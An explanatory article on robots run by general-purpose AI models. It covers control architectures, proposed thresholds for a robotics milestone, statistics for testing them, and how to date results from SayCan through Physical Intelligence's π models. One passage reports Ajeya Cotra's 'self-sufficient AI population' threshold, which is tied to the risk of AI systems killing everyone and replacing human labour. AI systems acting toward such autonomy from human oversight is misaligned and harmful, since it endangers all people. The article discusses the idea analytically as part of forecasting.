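# Timelines for embodied AI: dating, judging and forecasting robots run by general-purpose AI

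## How a general-purpose AI model can run a robot

Embodied AI is artificial intelligence that perceives and acts through a physical body, such as a robot arm, a four-legged machine or a humanoid, or through a simulated copy of one. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI*, describe it as a closed loop of perception, cognition and interaction: the system senses its surroundings, works out what to do, acts, and senses again. Not every robot qualifies. Fung, Bachrach and colleagues (2025), in *Embodied AI Agents*, exclude machines that a person steers from a distance and machines that follow pre-programmed instructions, since neither has the autonomy or adaptability of an AI agent. (They do admit on-screen avatars and smart glasses, which roboticists usually leave out.)

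General-purpose models such as Claude, GPT and Gemini developed separately from robotics. They learned from text, code and images, and each can draft a contract or explain a photograph without new training. Robots have had little of this flexibility. According to *Helix*, a 2025 announcement from the humanoid robot maker Figure, teaching a robot a single new behavior took either hours of expert programming or thousands of demonstrations. If a model that can already recognize a dishwasher could also move a robot's arm, it might eliminate much of that work.

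### The loop of sensing and moving

In *Claude plays robotics*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Berman, Ilie and colleagues (2026) gave several language models tasks such as using a robot arm to put a plate on a stove. The tasks took place in a simulator, a program that computes how machines and objects would move, so a dropped plate did no damage. The arm had a fixed base, seven motorized joints and, at its end, a gripper, which is a simple hand that opens and closes.

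On each turn, the model received camera images and readings from force sensors in the gripper. It had to find the plate in the images because nobody gave it the coordinates. It then output seven numbers: three to shift the gripper, three to rotate it, and one to open or close it. Conventional software converted these numbers into joint movements, and the next turn began with new images.

A full attempt can take hundreds of these turns. The gripper has to reach the plate, line up with the rim, close, lift, carry and let go, and a mistake at any step can make the attempt fail. But the model gets new images after every movement, so it may notice that the plate slipped and try again. A machine that replays a fixed sequence of motions cannot adjust, so it fails if someone has nudged the plate.

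A robot's policy is the program that turns what the robot senses into its next movement. Most modern policies are neural networks that learned from demonstrations. People recorded many of these demonstrations by teleoperation, which means controlling the robot themselves. Figure used about 500 hours of such recordings for Helix.

The difficulty depends greatly on the robot's body. The four-legged robot in Anthropic's tests had 12 joints and the humanoid 29, and both have to keep their balance. An arm on a fixed base can stop and wait for its next command, but a humanoid that stops in mid-stride falls over. So Berman and colleagues paused the simulator while a model worked out its next command to the legs, but kept it running when the command was for the arm.

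### Three ways to connect a general model

A general-purpose model can act as a planner that directs the policy, serve as the starting point for building the policy, or do the policy's job itself.

A planner outputs steps, usually in words. In SayCan, a Google system of 2022, a language model broke the job of cleaning up a spill into steps such as finding a rag and going to the spill. As the newsletter Understanding Robots explains, the model's broad knowledge helped here (for example, that a placemat makes a poor rag), but it could not produce the movements, so other software had to turn "pick up a rag" into motion. Newer products divide the work the same way. In the pair of models that Google DeepMind (2025) released as Gemini Robotics 1.5, one model writes an instruction for each step and the other carries it out. The planner issues one instruction per step, which may last seconds or minutes,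 while the controller below it issues commands many times a second. Instructions can also be numbers. In Anthropic's walking tests, models sent forward, sideways and turning speeds to a trained walking program that controlled the legs.

A planner can only direct a robot through instructions that the robot's controller will follow. Kim, Trevithick and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Frontier Reasoning and Robot Execution*, tested a controller whose training data was labeled only by whole subtasks, such as moving an apple into a bowl. It followed the instruction "move the arm down" about 11% of the time, compared with about 78% after training on finer labels.

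The other long-established route produces a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers take a model that already handles images and text and train it further on robot data until it outputs movements. Google's RT-2 of 2023 learned this way from 130,000 robot demonstrations. Its largest version ran on four AI chips outside the robot and produced one to three commands a second. Later VLAs are smaller and output a "chunk" of movement at a time. π0, from the start-up Physical Intelligence, needs 73 milliseconds to produce one second of motion. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes its successor, π0.7, as joining a four-billion-parameter language model from Google to an 860-million-parameter "action expert" that generates the motions. (Parameters are the adjustable numbers in a network, and their count is a rough measure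 of its size.) World action models are trained similarly but also learn to predict how the scene will change. A VLA needs only ordinary motor software beneath it. The result is a robot policy built from a general-purpose model, usually a small one, and is no longer general-purpose itself.

In direct control, the unmodified general model chooses the movement targets itself. *AgentRoboCritic* (2026) defines this as a model generating numerical commands, written as text, from an instruction, camera images and the history of the attempt. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is stricter. It requires that there be no learned policy between the model and the robot, and that the model's weights not have been tuned for the robot or the task.

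Their control interface is the software that determines what the model sees and which commands it can give. Each turn, the model receives three camera views, the position of both grippers and the joint angles. It responds with new values for any of 14 quantities, seven per arm: position in meters, orientation in degrees, and how far the gripper should open. Conventional software rejects the target if it is out of reach. Otherwise, the software plans a path for the joints, sends it to the robot at 25 positions a second, and reports how far from the target the gripper ended up. The model sets targets much less often. In Anthropic's tests, a turn with images typically took 5 to 15 seconds, or 15 to 60 seconds when two of the Claude models reasoned at length.

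People can disagree about how much help an interface may give a model before control stops being direct. Zhang and colleagues withheld ready-made "pick" and "place" commands, reasoning that these would solve part of the task outside the model, but they did supply a written description of each task and how the benchmark scored it. *VIA* (2026) lets the model move a copy of the gripper in a virtual workspace, inspect the result and adjust it before the real gripper moves. Small aids can make a large difference. The success rate of Claude Mythos Preview on ten tasks rose from 6% to 32% when Berman and colleagues added a cursor that the model could place on the gripper camera's image to identify an object and read off its distance.

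Many real systems mix these arrangements. In *Profiling a Frontier Agent with EBench*, Yao, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on the same simulated tasks in two setups. Astra gave every movement command in the first, while in the second it could also hand the robot to a trained policy for a set number of steps and then take over again. Both setups could be described as "Astra controls a robot", so the model's name alone isn't enough to tell how it was connected to the robot.

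### Why there are usually two programs

Roboticists often call the fast program System 1 and the slow one System 2, after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's names for quick and deliberate thought. System 1 is typically a trained policy that produces movements at a high rate. System 2 is typically a vision-language model that interprets the scene and picks the next subgoal. Figure explained the split by saying that vision-language models are "general, but not fast", while robot policies are "fast but not general".

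Size explains much of this. A bigger network does more arithmetic before each output, and a model that writes out its reasoning first takes longer still. The figures from Anthropic, Understanding Robots and Figure fit this pattern. The bottom row comes from Figure's *Introducing Helix 02*, which announced a third program, "System 0", for balance and contact.

| Program | Parameters | Output | Rate |
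|---|---|---|---|
| General models in Anthropic's tests, with images and no extended reasoning | mostly undisclosed | one command | every 5–15 seconds |
| RT-2, largest version | 55 billion | one gripper command | 1–3 per second |
| Helix, System 2 | 7 billion | a numerical summary of scene and goal | 7–9 per second |
| Helix, System 1 | 80 million | targets for the upper body | 200 per second |
| Helix 02, System 0 | 10 million | commands to the joint motors | 1,000 per second |

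In Helix, System 1 acts on the latest summary it has from System 2, even if that is a fraction of a second old, instead of waiting for a new one. Without an arrangement like this, the robot keeps stopping while the model computes what to do next. Kim and colleagues timed this on a task in which an arm builds a crossword from lettered cubes. In an hour, the arm moved for 2 minutes 40 seconds when GPT-6 Astra controlled it directly, and for a little over 9 minutes when Astra gave instructions to a fast local policy instead. Each setup was run only once.

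*When to Ask for Help* (Zhang, 2026) calculates how often the fast program should consult the slow one by weighing the time or money each consultation uses against the harm from errors. Suppose the fast program goes wrong with probability *p* at each step and stays wrong until the slow one corrects it. Let *c* be the penalty for each consultation and *w* the penalty for each step spent in error. Consulting every *k* steps adds *c*/*k* per step. An error lasts about *k*/2 steps before it is corrected, which adds roughly *wpk*/2 per step. The total is lowest at *k* = √(2*c*/(*wp*)), so if *c* is a hundred times higher, the slow program should be called a tenth as often. Real systems vary by more than that. In one closely coupled system, a call to the slow part took about as long as a single fast action, while a language model behind a paid internet service cost about a thousand times as much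 as a fast step. A fixed interval is best only if errors are equally likely at every step. If they cluster at hard moments, it is better to detect those moments and call the slow program then.

Researchers disagree about whether the split will last. Chong Zhang, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, told Understanding Robots that a single large model could plausibly do both the reasoning and the movement. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, doubted that Astra would take over everything, because it is slow and reacts poorly to sudden changes. It is also too large to run on board, so a robot would probably still need a small local model for when the connection drops. Isola (2026), in *Robot-Use Agents*, thinks the delays can be overcome, and notes that the slow model already runs in the cloud and doesn't have to be tuned to a particular machine, so any robot with an internet connection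 could become a tool for it.

### Four things that can be general

The phrase "general-purpose AI integrated with a robot" can describe more than one event, because "general-purpose" may refer to the AI model or the robot, and it is quite possible to have one without the other. *OpenAI disbands its robotics team*, Shao's (2026) report for Fortune, applies the term to AI models in the headline and to robots in the summary underneath.

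The model can be general in the sense that its makers trained it for many kinds of work, as with GPT-6 Astra. π0.7 isn't general in this sense, no matter how many chores it can do, because it is only for moving robots.

One general-purpose model can run many kinds of robot. Google DeepMind advertises *Gemini Robotics 2* as able to control "any type of robot", from two-armed machines to full humanoids. A new body may still require some preparation, as Google DeepMind (2026) offers a smaller version that adapts to one with a few hours of data. Physical Intelligence reports a clearer example of this generality. Its π0.7 model folded T-shirts with a pair of industrial arms in 80% of attempts, although nobody had collected folding data on that robot.

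A model can be general in the range of tasks it performs, but it is hard to say what counts as a new task. Physical Intelligence said that π0.7, when coached step by step, combined other skills to load a sweet potato into an air fryer. The Decoder found that the training data included a different robot arm opening an air fryer's drawer and putting a bottle inside. The company calls those episodes "quite different" from its test, but concedes that the dataset is so large that nobody can be certain which tasks are truly novel.

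Finally, a model can be general in the range of places where it works. *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026) describes a system from Figure that is meant to use learned skills in unfamiliar homes. The benchmark Yao and colleagues used tests a modest version of this, with separate trials for unseen backgrounds, unseen objects and reworded instructions.

A system can easily be general in one of these ways and not in others. A chat model that moves blocks on one table with one arm has a general model and perhaps nothing else. A humanoid that tidies strangers' kitchens, run by a network that can only control that humanoid, is general as to places and maybe tasks, but its model and body are both narrow. Either could appear under the same headline, and people who disagree about whether general-purpose AI has "arrived" in robots may have different cases in mind. Which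 case they mean affects when they would date the arrival, whether they would count a given announcement, and what they would expect next.

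## Deciding what would count as the milestone

To date the arrival of general-purpose AI in robots, forecasters first have to choose which event counts as the milestone. Proposed events range from making one cup of coffee to keeping a whole industrial economy running without humans. Two people who forecast 2027 and 2045 may therefore agree about how quickly robots will improve and disagree only about which event counts as the milestone.

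### Five proposed thresholds

Wang Xingxing, the founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, has proposed a test for what he calls the "ChatGPT moment" of robotics. According to Global Times's (2026) report of his August 2026 speech, the moment will come when robots, given only spoken or typed instructions, complete "roughly 80 percent of tasks across 80 percent of unfamiliar settings". The test measures breadth of both tasks and places, which Unitree's own robots lack. According to *CEO of viral backflipping robot company says robots are still years from 'ChatGPT moment'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), Wang admitted in the same speech that they need retraining for every new task.

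But Wang gave no list of tasks, and 80% of a hard list is a much greater achievement than 80% of an easy one. His wording has also changed. In August 2025, he required only that a humanoid smoothly hand a bottle of water to someone sitting in a large group in an unfamiliar place, according to Yicai Global's *Robotics Industry's 'ChatGPT Moment' Could Arrive in One to Five Years* (2025). By that November he had moved to the double 80%, with no training on the scene beforehand, according to The Next Web's *Unitree's founder says robots are nearing a 'ChatGPT moment'*. Even the reports of the August 2026 speech differ. Quiroz-Gutierrez and the direct quotation on Euronext both mention 80% of tasks in an unfamiliar environment or home, but not the second 80%.

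The coffee test grew out of a remark by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, who doubted in 2007 that a robot would ever walk into an unfamiliar house and make a cup of coffee, according to *Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012). A participant in a 2009 workshop turned the remark into a test and described it in the Foresight Institute's *AGI Roadmap meeting*. Adams and colleagues adopted it almost word for word. The robot starts at the door of a house whose occupant has no connection with its developers. It has to knock, explain itself, find the kitchen and the supplies, "make coffee to the householder's taste, and serve it in some other room". It may ask questions, but nobody may help it physically.

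A robot that did this would have combined conversation, navigation and object handling in an unfamiliar place, which is hard. But the test covers only one chore and doesn't set a time limit or say how many houses the robot must succeed in. Popular versions specify even less. In Wikipedia's *Artificial general intelligence*, the machine enters "an average American home", finds the coffee machine and pushes the proper buttons, but doesn't have to satisfy a householder. According to Assembly Magazine, Wozniak later challenged inventors to build a robot that could brew a perfect cup in his own house, which a team could prepare for by practicing in a copy of his kitchen.

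Jim Fan, a director of AI at the chipmaker Nvidia, presented a "physical Turing test" in a talk that the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital posted in May 2025. Humanoid Guide's *Jim Fan in Three Minutes* (2026) quotes his short version of the test as "you cannot tell whether a human or a robot did the task." The test measures the quality of the result, so a judge who inspects a neatly made bed can't see whether the job took four minutes or four hours, or whether somebody was steering the robot. The choice of task also matters, since a vacuumed floor may look the same whether a human or a robot vacuumed it.

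A well-known forecasting question, Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?* (2020), also includes a robotics requirement. The prediction market Manifold reproduces its criteria. The system must have "general robotic capabilities", of the type able to "satisfactorily assemble" a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari 312 T4 car, or an equivalent. It must do this autonomously when equipped with suitable actuators and given human-readable instructions. One demonstration is enough. Building the model requires precision over a long sequence of steps, but the robot doesn't have to work in an unfamiliar place, so its developers could arrange the workbench to suit it.

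The same system must also pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and score highly on exam questions and programming problems. A robot could build the car years before any system met all four conditions, so a forecast for the whole question shouldn't be read as a forecast for the car-building condition. The system must be "unified" rather than cobbled together from specialized parts. It is hard to say whether this excludes a general model that hands fine movements to a trained policy, as GPT-6 Astra did in some simulated trials.

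Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a far higher threshold, a "self-sufficient AI population", in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. This is a set of AI systems, together with their chips, power supply and robots, that could keep copying itself indefinitely even "if every human being suddenly dropped dead". Robots would have to maintain the power grid, mine quartz for silicon and put up buildings for the chips. Cotra wanted a milestone connected to the risk of AI killing everyone, since AI systems that did so before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy themselves.

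The self-sufficiency threshold is less suitable for dating progress in robotics. If people still maintain the power plants, the AI population may fail the definition even though robots could have taken over the work. Cotra considers it an advantage that the definition depends on deployment, because she expects companies to automate AI production as soon as they can. But nobody can run the test, and she expects a period when a few humans still do some of the work and no one knows how replaceable they are. The threshold is still useful for identifying substantive disagreement. In Cotra and Lee's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is nearly imminent, while the journalist Timothy B. Lee thinks it might never happen.

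### What two strangers need in writing

Two people who read about the same robot and judge it independently will reliably agree on whether it has reached the milestone only if the definition specifies the robot, the tasks, the settings, the help people may give, the time limit, the success rate, who runs the test and which date counts.

In *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*, the roboticist Benjie Holson covered more of these than most people have. He set 15 chores, from opening a door to washing a greasy pan, and filmed himself doing them. An entry had to be an uncut, real-speed video of a general-purpose robot working autonomously, and the robot could take up to ten times as long as Holson had. The first to succeed would win, though Holson reserved the right to be arbitrary in deciding whether an entry met the spirit of the rules.

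| Threshold | Tasks | Setting | Help allowed | Time limit | Required success | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang's 80/80 test | no list | unfamiliar | voice or text instructions | none | about 80% of tasks in 80% of settings | not stated |
| Coffee test, 2012 version | make and serve coffee | a stranger's home | answers to questions | none | not stated | not stated |
| Physical Turing test | any | not stated | not stated | none | result looks human-made | an observer |
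| Metaculus robot clause | build a model car | not stated | written instructions | none | once | developers, a demonstration or a committee |
| Self-sufficient AI population | everything AI needs to survive and multiply | the whole economy | none | indefinite | continuous | nobody can run it |
| Holson's contest | 15 chores | mostly unspecified | none | 10 times Holson's time | once, on video | Holson |

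Even Holson's rules left room for disagreement. In *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025), Physical Intelligence counted its key attempt as a gold medal, although its robot picked the key up off a table and Holson had specified that someone drop the keys into its hand. Holson's *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics: Part II* listed the original version as still unclaimed. The robot also peeled an orange with a tool, which Physical Intelligence conceded was against the rules.

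Reporting rules also matter. Manifold's *Will a human be created that is capable of passing Steve Wozniak's "The Coffee Test" before 2040?* is a parody of a coffee-test market. A user asked whether a local news story about a burglar making coffee would count. The answer was that it would, but that a public report giving the time taken might be hard to find.

The Metaculus criteria date the milestone to the day someone first publicly describes the system and its capabilities, even if the judgment that it qualifies comes later. Developers can meet the criteria with a "confident credible statement" and no demonstration, so people applying them would have to agree on which companies are credible.

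### Putting numbers on the 80/80 test

A robot that completes 80% of tasks in 80% of homes, and fails at everything in the rest, has an overall success rate of 64% (0.8 × 0.8). If it could do half the tasks in the remaining homes, the rate would be 74%. The version of the speech that Quiroz-Gutierrez reported doesn't limit the claim to 80% of homes. A robot that does 80% of tasks in any unfamiliar home succeeds 80% of the time. Depending on which account of the speech is used, the robot could therefore fail 36% or 20% of the time.

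"80% of tasks" is ambiguous too. It could describe a robot that always does the same eight chores out of ten and never manages the other two, or one that has an 80% chance of success at each of the ten. The first robot's owner knows which two chores to do by hand. The second robot's owner can't tell in advance which chores will go wrong, and the robot gets through all ten without a failure only about 11% of the time (0.8¹⁰).

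Testers can visit only a sample of homes, so a mediocre robot may pass by luck. If a robot can pass in a share *s* of all homes and the tester picks *n* homes at random, the chance that it passes in every one is *s*ⁿ. With *s* = 0.8, that chance is 5.5% for 13 homes and 4.4% for 14. The tester therefore needs at least 14 homes to rule out a true share below 80% at one-sided 95% confidence, which means that a robot below the threshold would have less than a 5% chance of passing in all of them. Passing in all 14 puts the lower confidence limit for the share at 0.05^(1/14), or about 0.81. If the robot fails in one home, the tester needs 22 homes in total to reach the same confidence, and if it fails in two, 30.

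Luck also affects the result inside each home. Suppose a robot passes in a home if it completes at least eight of ten tasks there. A robot with an 80% chance at every task in every home would seem to satisfy Wang comfortably, but it would pass in only 68% of homes. Its chance of passing in at least 28 of 30 homes would be about one in a thousand. A robot with a 90% chance at each task would pass in 93% of homes, and would pass the 30-home trial about 65% of the time.

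A robot therefore has to be considerably better than 80/80 to prove 80/80 this way. A more lenient tester could accept passes in 24 of 30 homes, an observed 80%. But a robot that can pass in only 70% of homes would then be accepted about one time in six.

### Could a narrow robot pass?

For any fixed test, developers can build a system that passes without being general. Adams and colleagues called one way of doing this the "big switch statement", in which developers write a separate program for each task in the test and add a switch that picks the right one. Physical feats are also a poor guide. At the 2026 World Humanoid Robot Games a robot ran 100 meters in 8.64 seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's world record, but *Humanoid robots may be able to sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) treats doing the laundry as the real test.

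A robot that does the laundry may not have reached the milestone either. Holson expected his hardest chores to take a year or more, but Physical Intelligence's robot completed 11 of the 15 within months, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it in months*. The company had trained its model further for each chore, usually with under nine hours of data, and the success rate averaged 52%. The contest required only one good video, and a robot that succeeds 52% of the time has a 97% chance of at least one success in five attempts. Holson told the magazine that the same robot might fail with a different table, different lighting and a different sock.

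These results also weaken an old argument for the coffee test, because training on demonstrations has made it much cheaper to teach a robot a single chore. The test's proposer reasoned that nobody would bother to hand-code coffee-making when it would be cheaper to build a coffeemaker into the robot, so the only economical way to pass was to build general learning skills. But a team that wanted the publicity could now record coffee-making in hundreds of kitchens and perhaps pass with a robot that could do little else.

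Yet the chores tested more than task-specific training. The successful versions all started from the same broadly trained robot model. When Physical Intelligence repeated the training with a standard vision-language model that had no general robot training, that model failed at every chore.

One response to the objection is to keep the test open and judge generality when the time comes. Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* resolves "yes" if its creator feels it would be absurd to call the winning system general. (A handful of traders put the chance at 76%.) Holson responded with a harder list, including fitted sheets, duvet covers and a hammer and nail. Making the test harder is fair in a contest, but it makes forecasting impossible, because nobody can estimate when robots will do "whatever robots can't do yet". A forecaster who loses can also always say that the real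 milestone is the next one.

As a compromise, Adams and colleagues suggested using fairly broad families of tasks in a setting drawn from a broad class, such as an arbitrary preschool instead of one chosen in advance. The rules for drawing tasks and places are fixed, so people can forecast the result, but developers don't know which ones will be drawn. Developers can still prepare for household chores in general, which is fine because that is the ability the test is meant to measure. A robot that passed would be general across homes but might be useless in a hospital or on a building site.

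### A full set of criteria

When will a robot first do most ordinary chores in homes it has never seen? This question is based on Wang's test, and the following criteria would let strangers resolve it.

1. Robot: Any shape qualifies if the robot can move between rooms by itself. The developers freeze its hardware and software before they learn which homes and tasks the tester has drawn, and nobody retrains it during the trial.
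2. Tasks: The tester writes at least 100 household chores, each with a stated end result and each taking an adult ten minutes or less. The tester publishes 20 as samples and keeps the rest sealed until the freeze. Each home gets ten sealed chores at random, with a new draw for any that the home isn't equipped for.
3. Settings: The tester draws inhabited homes at random from volunteers who have no tie to the developers. The system has no training data from these homes, and nobody tidies, maps or marks them for the robot.
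4. Help: The householder states each task in ordinary speech or text and may answer the robot's questions, but may not coach it through the steps. The task fails if anyone touches the robot or steers it from a distance. The robot may use computers elsewhere.
5. Time limit: The robot has ten times as long as an adult needs for the same task.
6. Success rate: A task succeeds if the robot reaches the end result in time, with no injury or breakage and no reset by a person. A home passes with eight tasks out of ten. The robot passes with 14 homes out of 14, 21 out of 22 or 28 out of 30, and the tester announces the number of homes beforehand.
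7. Tester: An organization with no financial stake in the developer or its competitors runs the trial and publishes every result, including failures. A robot that fails may not enter again for six months.
8. Date: The milestone date is the day on which the tester publishes a passing result. If there is none by the question's closing date, the answer is "not by then".
9. General-purpose AI: A second milestone has its own date. It requires a passing robot in which a general-purpose model, one that people also use for work unrelated to robots, chose either the steps or the movement targets throughout the trial.

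The ninth condition is there because Wang's test doesn't depend on which kind of model runs the robot. A robot run entirely by a specialized vision-language-action model could settle the first date without settling the second. A stricter forecaster could accept only direct control for the second date.

The six-month wait limits lucky passes. A robot that would succeed in exactly 80% of homes has a 4.4% chance of passing a single 14-home trial, but about a 36% chance of passing at least one of ten.

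The time limit is generous because this is a test of capability. A robot could pass while taking an hour and a half to do a ten-minute chore, and few people would buy such a robot. Anyone more interested in usefulness can lower the multiple and keep the other conditions.

Unlike the looser thresholds, these criteria require somebody to organize a trial. A forecaster therefore has to estimate both when a robot could pass and how long it will then take for an independent tester to visit at least 14 homes and publish the results. If that delay is likely to be long, the forecast date should be later than when the forecaster expects robots to have the ability.

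## Dating what has already happened

Even with an agreed definition, one piece of work can have half a dozen dates. *Language Models as Zero-Shot Trajectory Generators* (Kwon, Di Palo and Johns, 2023) reported that OpenAI's GPT-4 could plan the movements of a robot arm without training on robot data. GPT-4 had been available since March 2023, and the researchers posted the study that October. Three workshops accepted early versions. A journal received the manuscript on December 27 and accepted a revised version on May 13, 2024. Two careful people could therefore date the same event 14 months apart.

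### Four kinds of date

The first public demonstration is the natural choice for dating when something became possible, since repetitions and products usually come later. But it is also the weakest evidence, because the developer decides which attempts to film, and viewers often can't tell what the robot had practiced or how many times it failed.

A paper normally adds the method, the tasks and the number of trials, so readers can judge whether the system meets their definition. Waiting for the paper may add little delay. *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) announced that model on September 25, 2025, and Google DeepMind's paper followed in October. If a paper has both a posting date and a journal date, the posting date is usually better, because other researchers could use the result from then on. But a result that appears only in the journal version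 should get the later date. The journal version by Kwon and colleagues, for example, includes experiments that the workshop versions lacked.

Repetition by outsiders is much stronger evidence, since it shows that the result didn't depend on one laboratory's robots, rooms or staff. When it happens depends heavily on what the developer lets outsiders use. In 2022, Google researchers released code for SayCan, their system for planning a robot's chores, but not PaLM, the language model behind it. The public version used GPT-3, a tabletop of colored blocks and bowls, and an object detector in place of a trained part of the original, so people who ran it were trying the same idea but not repeating the kitchen experiment.

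The date of release to users matters most to people who care about effects, such as employers and regulators. It is easy to check, but it reflects business decisions as well as technical progress. It can also differ between parts of one product. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) reports that the reasoning model that plans a robot's steps became publicly available on July 30, 2026, while the model that moves the robot went only to early-access partners, so the July 2026 release date applies only to the planner.

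Developers usually demonstrate specialized robot models before releasing them, if they release them at all. General-purpose models are often released before anyone demonstrates them on a robot. GPT-4 had been on sale for seven months before Kwon and colleagues posted their results. GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3, 2026, and an OpenAI employee showed it painting with a cheap robot arm the following week, as Understanding Robots recounts. A general-purpose model may therefore have an ability for months before anyone connects it to a robot and finds out.

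For most purposes, the best default is the date of the first public report with enough detail to show that the system met the definition. Whichever date people use, they should say what kind of date it is, since "by April 2022, in a paper" is harder to misread than "2022".

### An early claim to generality

People have announced general-purpose robots before. Between 1966 and 1972, the Stanford Research Institute, now SRI International, developed Shakey, a wheeled machine with a television camera. A user typed a command, such as to push a block off a platform, and Shakey's software planned a series of steps and carried them out in specially prepared rooms. Histories of robotics often describe Shakey as the first general-purpose mobile robot able to reason about its own actions. In 1970, Life magazine called it the first "electronic person".

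The description made sense next to the factory arms of the time, which repeated one motion. But programmers had written Shakey's knowledge of blocks, doors and ramps by hand, and none of it covered sponges or soft drinks. Shakey used one program to plan and simpler routines to move the machine, and SayCan divided the work in much the same way 50 years later. The difference in 2022 was that the planner drew its knowledge from a language model trained on text.

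### 2022 and 2023: from choosing steps to choosing movements

SayCan ran on a wheeled robot with one arm and a two-fingered gripper. Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, noticed that a language model asked about a spill might recommend a vacuum cleaner to a robot that had none. They therefore restricted SayCan to a fixed list of skills that the robot had already learned. For each skill, the language model PaLM estimated the probability that it was the right next step, and a separate network, trained on robot experience, estimated the probability that the robot would complete it from its current position. SayCan multiplied the two probabilities and picked the skill with the highest product.

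Suppose "pick up the sponge" gets 0.5 for relevance but only 0.1 for feasibility, because no sponge is in view, and "find a sponge" gets 0.3 for relevance and 0.9 for feasibility. The products are 0.05 and 0.27, so the robot looks for a sponge. SayCan then adds this step to the history and repeats the calculation until the model selects "done".

Ahn and colleagues tested SayCan on 101 instructions and had people judge the results. In a mock kitchen, where the robot had learned its skills, SayCan chose a valid plan for 84% of the instructions and the robot completed 74%. In a real office kitchen, the figures were 81% and 60%. Planning was only slightly worse there, so most of the drop in completion came from the robot's movements. When they added tasks involving drawers, all 21 plans were correct, but the robot carried out only a third of them. They also replaced PaLM with a weaker language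 model, and completion in the mock kitchen fell from 74% to 61%. The robot's skills hadn't changed, so a better general model could evidently make the same robot more capable.

PaLM received only text, so information about the robot's surroundings reached it indirectly, through the feasibility estimates. In March 2023, *PaLM-E* (Driess, Xia and colleagues, 2023) fed camera images into the language model itself and used it to direct two real robots. The training data was mostly text and pictures from the internet, with about 9% from robots. On a tabletop, PaLM-E gave an instruction about once a second to a policy that moved the arm five times a second. In a kitchen, it could make a new plan when somebody interfered with the task.

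PaLM-E was still a planner, but it was arguably the first general-purpose model to plan from a robot's camera images. Training on robot data can destroy a model's other abilities. The smallest version of PaLM-E lost 87% of its performance at generating language, while the largest, with 562 billion parameters, lost about 4%. PaLM-E's kitchen trials are weaker evidence than SayCan's because Driess and colleagues described them without giving a success rate.

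Google DeepMind's RT-2, published in July 2023, output the movements itself. Each command was a string of eight whole numbers (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023, *RT-2*). Seven did the same jobs as the seven in Anthropic's arm tests, and the other was used to end the attempt. The movement values ran on a scale of 256 steps. The model learned to answer "what action should the robot take?" with such a string, just as it would answer a question about a photograph in words. Its robot data came from 13 robots working in an office kitchen over 17 months.

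In about 6,000 trials, RT-2 applied knowledge from the web to movements it had learned from robot data. It could choose a rock as an improvised hammer, or an energy drink for someone who was tired. Brohan and colleagues found that its movements stayed within the range of that robot data, so it could pick up an unfamiliar object but couldn't learn a new physical skill, such as tying a knot, by reading about it.

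"RT-2: Vision-Language-Action Models Transfer Web Knowledge to Robotic Control" introduced the term "vision-language-action model" for an existing vision-language model trained further to control robots. July 2023, when it was published, is a reasonable date for the start of the category. Gato, a 2022 network, is an earlier candidate, but it was trained from scratch for vision, language and action rather than built on an existing vision-language model. RT-2 is also a borderline case of a general-purpose model. It was trained on robot data as well as web data, but it could still answer ordinary questions about images.

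The GPT-4 study of October 2023 used no robot training. Kwon and colleagues used one Sawyer research arm with a two-fingered gripper and took 30 everyday tasks from recent robotics papers, including opening a bottle cap and wiping a plate with a sponge. They ran each task five times with the objects in random positions. A vision program located the objects and gave GPT-4 their dimensions and coordinates. GPT-4 then wrote a program that produced a long list of gripper positions, and the arm moved through all of them without any new visual input.

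The arm could do most of the 30 tasks. In drawing complicated shapes, such as a circle or a five-pointed star, GPT-4 succeeded 60% of the time when it wrote code and 10% of the time when it listed the positions itself.

Kwon and colleagues claimed a narrowly defined "first". Their method needed only a language model and a vision program, while each of the six earlier methods they compared it with, including SayCan and RT-2, needed at least one extra aid, such as robot training data, ready-made motions, worked examples or software that optimized the path.

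This counts as direct control under the 2026 definition of Zhang and colleagues but not under the one in *AgentRoboCritic*, also from 2026, because GPT-4 worked from coordinates instead of camera images. The choice of definition moves the date by almost three years.

### 2024 to 2026: the companies' robot models

In March 2024, Figure released a video of its humanoid Figure 01 talking with a man who asked for something to eat. The robot handed him an apple and explained its choice while clearing up trash. Figure had announced a partnership with OpenAI two weeks before. By Figure's account, OpenAI's model interpreted the images, held the conversation and chose which learned behavior to run, while Figure's own networks produced the movements. This was the same arrangement as SayCan's, with speech and a humanoid body added. Figure gave no success rate.

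Figure's founder, Brett Adcock, ended the partnership with OpenAI in February 2025, saying that Figure had made a breakthrough with its own AI. A demonstration can show that a combination worked once, but not that anyone kept using it. A timeline that dates the arrival of OpenAI's models in humanoids to March 2024 would also have to record that Figure stopped using them 11 months later.

Later that month, Figure announced the first Helix, which controlled a humanoid's whole upper body, including individual fingers. In the company's video, two robots worked together to put away groceries they had not seen before. The slower of Helix's two programs was still a vision-language model, but it was small enough to run on the robot. Figure had previously used another company's general-purpose model, but it built Helix as a specialized model on top of an open one.

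Physical Intelligence's models are harder to date as a group because each added something different. π0, from October 2024, folded laundry and cleared tables using several kinds of robot arm. In February 2025, the company published the model's weights so outsiders could run it on their own robots. π0.5 followed in April 2025 and tidied kitchens and bedrooms in homes that had contributed no training data. Later that year, a version of π0.6 improved through practice on real robots and made espresso drinks for hours at a stretch. π0.7, in 2026, combined skills it had learned separately, as in the air fryer test. Dating "the π models" to October 2024 is therefore accurate for the use of one model on several robots, but too early for the work in unfamiliar homes or the combining of skills.

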